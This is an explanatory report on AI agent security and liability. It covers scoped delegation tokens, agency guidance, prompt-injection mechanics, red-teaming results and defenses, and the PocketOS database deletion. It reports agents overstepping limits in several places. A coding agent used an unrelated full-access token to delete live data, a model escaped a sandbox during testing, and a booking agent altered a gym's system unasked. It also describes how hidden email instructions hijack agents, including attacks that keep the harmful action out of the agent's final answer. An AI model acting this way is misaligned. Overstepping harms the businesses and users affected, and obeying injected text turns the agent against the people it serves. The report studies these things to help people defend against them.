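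If the client's office is across town, the calendar agent might ask a second agent to work out the travel time. The simplest method is to pass on its token. But ordinary tokens work for whoever holds them, so the travel agent could then read Maria's whole calendar, and its access would be logged as the calendar agent's. It is better for the calendar agent to exchange its token for a narrower one at the authorization server.

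| | Calendar agent's token | Travel agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | Maria | Maria |
| Who is acting | Calendar agent | Travel agent, at the calendar agent's request |
| What it allows | Reading all events | Reading the times and places of Tuesday's events |
| Valid for | Ten minutes | Two minutes |

The travel agent can't get more authority than the calendar agent had, and the log shows who did what. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, points to several standards that help with this. Rich Authorization Requests allow a permission as specific as "Tuesday's events". Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, carry the limits along a chain of agents. Another extension ties a token to a key that only the right agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it.

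Expiry times matter because revoking a token doesn't always work immediately. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. For Maria's agent, that means a revoked token would work for ten more minutes at most. But developers in a hurry often give agents keys that last for months and give access to a whole service. NIST warns that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

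### What a valid token can't prove

A token shows that Maria gave permission for a kind of action, but not that she meant the agent to take a particular action. Suppose she later allows the agent to edit her calendar and tells it to "clear Friday afternoon". She wants it to move her own drawing time, but it cancels a site inspection that took six weeks to arrange. The service carries out the request because the token is valid.

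Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how a company could log that intent reliably. A stated intent would help Maria's firm find out what went wrong. It is weaker as a safeguard, because the model that misread her instruction would also write the statement.

Least privilege is also hard to apply to an agent that picks its own steps. If the calendar agent might need to see colleagues' calendars, the firm can grant access to all of them in advance, which is too much, or have the agent ask each time. NIST compares frequent requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Combining data creates a further problem. Each partner's calendar may be harmless on its own, but together they could reveal upcoming layoffs, which a check on each calendar separately wouldn't catch.

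All these protections disappear if Maria gives the agent her password, because the calendar service can't tell the two apart. The agent can delete whatever she can delete, the log records its actions as hers, and the firm can't shut the agent out without also changing her password. Something similar happens when an agent runs on her laptop under her own user account. For that case, NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that limits what the agent can reach.

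NIST recognizes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. But if a shop doesn't issue tokens to outside agents, its customers must still share a login or do without the agent. A technical standard also can't remove Perplexity's incentive to disguise its agent.

The concept paper mostly avoids this conflict because it covers agents inside organizations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, since a company controls both its agents and the systems they use.

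### A research proposal for the open internet

Tobin South and colleagues had already proposed a more specific design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Like NIST, they build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard based on OAuth. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do. A website that had never dealt with Maria's agent could check all three before letting it in.

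They also propose turning permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. Maria might write "you can move internal meetings, but leave clients alone", and a language model would translate this into a list of allowed actions for her to review. This goes further than the concept paper, which only asks how to set least privilege for unpredictable agents. The model could still mistake a client for a colleague, but Maria could catch the error before the agent acts, and the service would then apply the same rule every time.

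South and colleagues offer a design, while NIST plans to build examples with real products, which should reveal practical problems that may not be apparent from a design. Each website will still have to decide whose tokens to trust, because neither a token format nor a laboratory test can settle that question.

### The privacy objection

SpruceID, a company that sells identity technology, told NIST that every working agent needs a unique identifier traceable to a responsible legal person. This would help people harmed by an agent find somebody to sue. It would also create a record of what people do through their agents. Someone who asks an agent to compare HIV clinics or divorce lawyers may not want each website to receive an identifier that can be traced to them.

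Agent credentials could also concentrate power. If websites admit only agents with credentials from a few large companies, those companies can exclude competitors and people who run their own open-source agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, favors exploring agent identifiers but discusses privacy and the concentration of power as problems.

One reply is that the identification required should depend on the action. An agent that reads a public page needs no more identification than a person does, but one that moves money needs more. Identifying an agent inside a logged-in account also reduces privacy only slightly, because the service has already identified the user.

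Technical methods can also answer much of the worry about websites. OpenID Connect can give a user a different identifier at each website, so two sites can't match their records by comparing identifiers. Newer cryptographic methods let someone prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name. These methods do less about the organization that issues the credentials, which may still see where the user goes, and a government could order it to hand over its records. China's planned registration platform raises the same concern. The objection is therefore strongest against a universal register and fairly weak against an agent token that Maria's firm issues for its own calendar.

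### Rival protocols and the bodies that write them

Agents also need common formats for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects them to each other. Both now belong to projects under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. In December 2025 it set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the Model Context Protocol from Anthropic. The new foundation's first members were American companies, but Huawei and Lenovo have since joined.

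China is promoting its own Agent Interconnection Protocol, but the American and Chinese camps overlap. Huawei, for example, belongs to both the Linux Foundation's group and China's November convention. A company that sells in both markets has good reason to support both systems.

Differences in message format are also easier to resolve than questions of trust. Suppose the furniture exporter in Ningbo has an agent with a Chinese identity code, and the agent contacts a shipping company in Rotterdam that uses Agent2Agent. A gateway program could translate the messages, but the shipping company would still have to decide whether to trust the Chinese register that issued the code.

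The security layer beneath agent protocols mostly comes from internet standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to anyone, wrote OAuth and is developing Transaction Tokens. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, and the FIDO Alliance, known for passkeys, is studying how to link an agent's credentials to its user. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth to authorize agents, so the IETF's decisions could matter more for security than which message format is most widely adopted. NIST can advise these bodies and test their standards, but it doesn't control them.

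### How a voluntary standard becomes a measure of care

NIST can't fine a private company for ignoring its guidelines, but a customer can write them into a contract. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) also expects agent standards to influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions.

Guidelines can also serve as evidence in court. Suppose Maria's firm gives the calendar agent a permanent key to every employee's calendar. A thief copies the key from a log and publishes the details of a client's secret building project. If the client sues for negligence, it must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. An expert witness could point out that NIST's guidelines on tokens were available and addressed this kind of theft, and that short-lived tokens cost little. The judge or jury may treat this as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The firm could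 reply that NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers, and that similar small firms don't follow them.

Following a standard usually helps a legal defense but doesn't guarantee its success, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings. A federal appeals court held the owners liable, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

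Some states go further by statute. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defense to certain data breach claims if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A similar defense for agents would need a document that companies can follow. The token guidelines could partly meet that need, but companies can't conform to a concept paper that consists mostly of questions.

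## Joint security guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

A valid token shows that an agent has permission to act, but not whether a stranger has misled it. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand addressed this danger, among others, in their joint guidance of May 1, 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organizations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly. Tests from 2026 support much of this caution. The best models now resist most attacks, but a persistent attacker still gets through, and some of the strictest protections halve the work an agent completes.

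### Who wrote the guidance and what force it has

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cybersecurity centers of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NSA (2026) dates its announcement April 30, while ASD's ACSC (2026) and CISA (2026) give May 1. The dates probably differ because May 1 begins in Canberra when it is still the morning of April 30 in Washington.

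The guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, isn't legal advice, but like NIST's token guidelines, it could serve as evidence in a negligence case. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry rather than for someone who signs up for Muse at home.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is stricter than current practice. They note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense. They don't list which tasks count as low-risk, but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by likely impact and reversibility. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organization may be able to simplify or drop the task instead.

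### Five kinds of risk

The agencies group the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and can then approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker who controls an add-on uses those old approvals to reach customer accounts. |
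| Behavior | A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs. |
| Structural | Agents that pass tasks to each other also pass on invented results, and one of them picks a malicious tool. |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it. |

Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. In August 2026, ABC News reported on an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user wanted a class but hadn't approved either action. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian agency used the case to remind organizations of the guidance.

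The agencies give separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Developers should give each agent its own identity, test it with simulated attacks, and build in ways for people to interrupt it and to restore an earlier version that worked. Deployers should give the agent little access at first and extend it gradually. They should also decide who is accountable for errors and configure the agent to stop and ask a person when a situation is unclear.

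The agencies make more than 100 recommendations but don't rank them. A bank with a security department can work through such a list, but a small company may struggle to tell which recommendations matter most.

### Why a stranger's text can steer an agent

Traditional security concentrates on who can log in. Suppose a veterinary clinic uses an agent to read its email, book appointments and pay suppliers. Without the agent, a stranger who wanted the client list would have to steal a password or break into the server. With the agent, the stranger can send the clinic an email containing a hidden request for the list. The agent will open the email as part of its normal work, and it already has access to the list.

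Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example and points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that summarizes it.

Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field of a web form, such as the one for a name, and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form to the database separately, so that the database never runs what was typed into the form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post from Britain's NCSC, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. As with the hotel page in the Lisbon example, the clinic's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text. A developer can label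 the email as untrusted, but the model has only learned to respect such labels, and nothing guarantees that it will.

Britain's NCSC prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special access for someone who lacks that access. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. The NCSC's post calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't make that check reliably.

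*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns this into a mathematical result. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in the same internal form without an enforced separation. The proof has three parts:

- The model can't reliably recover where a piece of text came from.
- Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next.
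- Training covers a finite number of examples, while there are infinitely many ways to phrase an instruction.

The proof shows that attackers' success rate can't be zero, but it could still be very low. The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, an old flaw in which excess input overwrites a program's memory. Engineers took decades to contain that flaw with layers of protection and safer programming languages.

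### What each protection can and cannot stop

**Least privilege** works even if the model is completely fooled, as with the read-only token for Maria's calendar. But it can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs, such as an email assistant's permission to mark messages as read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A malicious message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

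**Isolation**, for example in a sandbox, keeps a hijacked email agent away from the clinic's X-ray archive or payroll. The agent can still damage anything inside the sandbox, and the sandbox may have flaws. Anthropic reports that during external testing its model exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

**Separating untrusted text from sensitive actions** is more ambitious. One model plans the work from the clinic's request alone and isn't given the supplier's email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the invoice number and the amount. The email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still contain a false amount. This design is also poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the email says. The six agencies recommend a simpler version, in which agents have separate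 roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries between them.

**Approval points** can catch a suspicious payment before it goes out, although people who approve many requests tend to stop checking them carefully. The approver should see facts taken directly from the underlying system, since a hijacked agent may describe its action misleadingly. The agencies add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker can try to persuade it that approval is unnecessary.

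**Logging** helps the clinic discover an attack and find out which clients to warn, though it doesn't stop the attack. The agencies recommend preventing agents from changing their own logs and requiring human approval before anyone deletes them. Logs can also be misleading, as in the procurement scenario, where the attacker's payments look legitimate because a trusted agent made them.

**Revocation** cuts off an agent's access, and it works faster with short-lived credentials. In a notice of July 24, ASD's ACSC also advised having ways to interrupt or halt an agent while it works. Neither measure reverses what the agent has already done. The clinic can restore a deleted appointment from a backup but can't get back a client list that a stranger has received. An agent can also do serious damage before anyone reacts, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

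### How often attackers succeed

Dziemian and colleagues analyzed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The main results covered 37 scenarios in which the agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and show no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

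Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. CAISI, the NIST center that took part in the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

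These rates could overstate the danger, because participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one exchange with the agent.

An average success rate can also understate the danger. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sent a different email to each of a thousand clinics might expect five successes. But when the researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker could test emails privately until one worked, then send that one to all thousand clinics. If the clinics used similar agents, hundreds of those attacks might succeed. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

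More recent models do better. Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks like those in its competitions, and Anthropic published the results in September 2026. Given 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of hijacking Claude Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

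The same document shows that a model that looks nearly immune to a benchmark of known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. On coding tasks, the benchmark attacks had a 0.3% chance of success within 15 attempts. Gray Swan then used an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Adding detectors that inspect incoming text before the model acts on it reduced this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. However, the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which few criminals could do.

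### What defenses cost in usefulness

A defense can stop every attack by making the agent do nothing, so researchers also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Three papers from 2026 compare attacks stopped with tasks completed. *The Devil is in the Context* tests several defenses on newly generated attacks. *AutoDojo* examines a filter called PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* examines Progent, which enforces limits on an agent's tool calls from outside the model.

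| Defense | Method | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A language model looks for injected instructions and removes them | 17.5%, 7.5% | 90% with it |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from untrusted text | 17.5%, 2.5% | 27.5% with it |
| PIGuard | Flags text that looks like an attack | Under 10%, 0% | 89.5% without, 54.4% with |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 25.8%, 4.2% | 47.5% without, 20.8% with (workplace messaging) |

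The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't show which defense is best overall. A small sample also limits the comparison between PromptArmor and CaMeL. Every attack rate in that test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the gap between the two may be only two attacks.

PromptArmor seems to offer the best trade-off, but it depends on recognizing an attack, and attackers can rephrase. *AutoDojo* shows this weakness in PIGuard, which stopped every known attack but only 91.8% of attacks adapted to it. The 8.2% that succeeded is a higher rate than the known attacks achieved with no defense.

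Progent held up better. An attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. This was one handmade attack, so others might succeed more often. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. On office tasks such as email and calendars, the standard attack never succeeded even without Progent, so adding it gave no measurable protection, while the share of tasks completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

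How users phrase their requests also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* sorted tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, attackers succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request was most open and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. If the clinic tells its agent to "deal with this invoice", the agent can mistake an instruction in the invoice for part of the job. That mistake is much less likely if the clinic says "Pay A$240 to our usual feed supplier". But people want agents largely so that they don't have to specify everything.

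### Train the model or limit the damage?

Developers can train a model to recognize and ignore injected instructions, or they can limit what it can do, on the assumption that somebody will eventually mislead it. Most serious proposals, including the six-agency guidance, combine the two but disagree about how much to rely on the model. The guidance recommends training agents on simulated attacks and says that input filters "partially mitigate" the risk.

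One argument for training is that models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. A clinic could greatly reduce its risk by choosing a more resistant model, without giving up any of the agent's functions. Training can also help against attacks that permissions can't stop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that limits on an agent's actions work well against attacks that make it break a set boundary, such as by using a forbidden tool, but fail against attacks that distort its reasoning within those boundaries. If a fake review leads the clinic's agent to choose an overpriced supplier from the approved list, every action it takes is allowed, so only better judgment by the model or a person would catch the problem. Existing text filters also fail against such attacks, so training would have to improve considerably.

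But training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist hijacking, and a new model can be worse at it than an old one. In Gray Swan's adaptive coding test, the attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 far more often than the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, which it hijacked in 0.3% of attempts. A spending limit of A$500 stays the same when the developer updates the model. The clinic can also use the limit to calculate the most it could lose, which it can't do with a hijacking rate of 1%.

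The main objection to strict limits is that they remove the reason for having an agent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC post mentions one proposed solution whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The results for CaMeL and Progent suggest this is a real problem. The six agencies accept some loss of capability and advise putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The NCSC post goes further, saying that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

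How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on its job. The clinic pays the same dozen suppliers every month, so restricting payments to their existing accounts would block most thefts and hardly slow the agent down. A personal shopping agent is harder to protect this way, because its users want it to read pages from unfamiliar sellers and then spend money there. A spending cap would limit each loss, but a list of approved shops would make the agent much less useful.

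## The PocketOS deletion and American liability law

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, although nobody had told it to delete anything. PocketOS got its data back within days. If it hadn't, it could reasonably have argued that its suppliers were careless, but American law would probably have left PocketOS and its customers with most of the loss.

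### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the company's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, roughly the cloud equivalent of a hard disk.

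To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for every other command on Railway's system. The agent sent a single command that deleted the volume holding the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

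On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

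Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report, Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), includes no reply from either.

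When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A court should give the confession little weight as evidence of what caused the deletion, and the log of commands is better evidence. A language model generates such an explanation afterward from the text in its context, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong.

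### Four possible defendants

Suppose Railway had been unable to restore the data, and PocketOS had lost $400,000 in refunds, staff time and departing customers. PocketOS could consider suing three companies, and the rental businesses could sue PocketOS.

| Company | Its part | Best argument against it | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the model | The model chose a destructive step that nobody requested | Other companies decided what the model could reach |
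| Cursor | Made the coding tool | It advertised guardrails that didn't stop the deletion | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it |
| Railway | Ran the cloud service | One command could erase live data immediately | The command came with a valid token |
| PocketOS | Used the agent | It stored the token and had no recent backup elsewhere | It didn't know how much the token allowed |

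### Negligence

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that courts compensate.

Railway looks like the easiest defendant. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, so it knew of a cheap precaution and hadn't applied it to commands sent by software. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway's post as an apparent admission of some culpability. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later fix to prove carelessness, but PocketOS could cite the delay that already existed in the dashboard.

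Railway could reply that its documentation described such deletions as permanent, as an employee told the April 13 customer. That reply is weaker if, as Crane says, Railway promotes its service to people who use coding agents, because an agent may send a command without reading the documentation.

Cursor would struggle to call the accident unforeseeable. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files and kept running commands after its user had told it to stop, and a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug. Such accidents have continued with other tools. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

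A claim against Anthropic would be harder. PocketOS would have to identify a change to the model's training or testing that a reasonable developer would have made, and show that it would have prevented this deletion. *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 paper, suggests that courts consider who is best able to prevent a harm and what care is reasonable. Railway could have prevented this deletion with a delay it had already built, but no developer knows how to train a model that never chooses a bad action.

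Under California's comparative fault rule, PocketOS's own mistakes would reduce any damages it won. If a court put 40% of the blame on PocketOS, a $400,000 award would fall to $240,000. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects negligence to become the main basis for claims about agents because it is flexible, and says courts may examine how carefully a business chose its AI vendor.

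### Product liability and purely economic loss

Product liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its own design, such as a cracked bottle. A bad decision by a model that works as designed isn't a manufacturing defect. PocketOS would have to argue that the design itself was defective, and many states then require proof of a reasonable alternative design, which makes the claim resemble negligence. For Railway, a delay before deletion would be such an alternative. PocketOS could also argue that Cursor or Anthropic failed to warn it about the risks of an agent acting alone.

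Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death. Nobody was hurt at PocketOS, so the economic-loss rule matters there. It generally prevents claimants from using negligence or product liability to recover lost money unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. The owner of a rental car could sue for the damage if an agent steered a forklift into it, but the rule would generally bar these claims if the agent deleted a booking for the car, because the owner would have lost only money.

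PocketOS could argue that the database was its property, but American courts disagree about whether data counts as property. The EU's new product liability rules cover some lost data, but not data used for business. The rental companies would have a weaker case than PocketOS. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles that had lost customers when residents moved away but had suffered no property damage. The rental companies likewise lost business because of someone else's accident.

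California makes an exception for some work that the parties specifically intended to affect the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for delays in renovating its premises, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. Cursor sells a general coding tool, so it would be hard to argue that its sale to PocketOS was intended to affect particular rental companies.

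Courts apply the rule because one mistake at a cloud provider can cost thousands of businesses and their customers money, and without the rule liability would have no obvious limit. Judges also prefer that companies dealing with each other divide such risks by contract.

### Contract

PocketOS has contracts with Cursor and Railway, and contract law compensates financial losses. But software companies usually sell their services "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap any remaining claim at about a year's fees. If PocketOS had paid Cursor $2,400 a year on such terms, it could recover at most $2,400 of its $400,000 claim. Courts normally enforce these terms between businesses.

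California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or willful injury, so PocketOS might argue that Cursor's advertising was fraudulent. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. This wording is weaker than a promise to stop all such commands, and PocketOS would also have to prove that Cursor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

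PocketOS may have no contract with Anthropic, since it used the model through Cursor. Its own contracts with the rental companies probably limit its liability too. The loss could then fall on small businesses that, in Crane's words, "had no idea any of it was possible".

### Agency law

An employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Since American law treats software as a tool, this rule could apply to an AI agent only by analogy. Because the agent was working for PocketOS when it deleted the database, the analogy could help a rental company sue PocketOS, but it wouldn't help PocketOS sue Anthropic or Cursor.

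Agency principles could also help Railway, which received a command with PocketOS's valid token and could reasonably treat it as coming from PocketOS. A court could hold Anthropic liable under these principles only if it accepted something like Lee's argument that developers are hidden principals of the agents they build.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Srinivasan, 2026). In a dispute over the PocketOS deletion, this would apply to Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS. Railway didn't develop, modify or use the agent, so it could apparently still blame a "rogue customer AI".

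AB 316 removes one defense without creating a new kind of liability. A claimant must still prove carelessness or a defect, causation, and a loss that the law compensates. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other companies' fault. Anthropic couldn't argue that the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that the model would have done no harm if Railway's token had carried narrower permissions. AB 316 also leaves the economic-loss rule and contractual caps on liability in place.

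Another problem, Srinivasan points out, is that the law assumes a simple chain in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require technology for tracing agents' actions before courts have to improvise.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed agents at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson criticized language that treats agents like people, because such language can shield companies from liability for results they caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, Ferguson said, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. He thinks existing law should get a chance to work before Congress writes new rules.

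The comparison fits an agent that sends spam at its user's request, but it fits PocketOS less well because nobody asked the agent to delete the database. If the software isn't responsible, there is still the question of which company is. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, discusses PocketOS alongside Ferguson's remarks and expects responsibility to follow whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, which in this case could be three different companies.

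Ferguson was more protective of AI developers exactly two years earlier, when he was a commissioner. The FTC had accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive people, because one feature could write fake product reviews. Its complaint didn't identify any published fake reviews. Ferguson (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses makes its supplier liable only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it unlawfully. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, while he was chairman (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025).

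The two positions are compatible. The 2026 remarks deny companies an excuse for what their agents do, while the dissent protects a supplier from blame for a customer's misconduct it had no reason to expect. Together they put more pressure on businesses that use agents than on developers of general-purpose models. A developer that misleads customers gets no such protection. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, Ferguson wants the FTC to pursue companies that misrepresent what their AI can do. The FTC might therefore be more likely to target Cursor's advertised guardrails than the deletion itself.

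Ferguson's remarks don't bind courts, and PocketOS couldn't sue under the statute he relies on because only the FTC can enforce it. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering safety controls on agents.

### Gaps for model developers

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had reached outside systems during tests. The disclosures led commentators to ask whether the law covers such cases (for example, Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*). The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

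Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The main hacking statute requires intent, which was also a difficulty for more autonomous versions of Perplexity's Assistant. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in existing law, especially for model developers. A developer often has no contract with the person harmed, can point to choices that other companies made, and holds most of the evidence about how it trained the model.

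Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts liability law less than people assume. That seems right for an agent that causes a car crash, since courts have long experience with injuries from complicated machines. It is less reassuring for the rental companies, whose problem is the economic-loss rule. That rule is much older than AI, but agents that work mostly with data and money will cause many purely financial losses.

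Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that would affect developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they don't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. That bill probably wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its agent used a valid token and didn't need any hacking skill. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

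### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. A small calculation shows how each rule affects a company's decisions.

Suppose the maker of a coding tool can spend $10,000 on a safeguard that eliminates a 2% risk of a customer losing $1 million to an accidental deletion. The expected loss without the safeguard is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000, so the safeguard is worth its price. Judge Learned Hand proposed this kind of comparison as a test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

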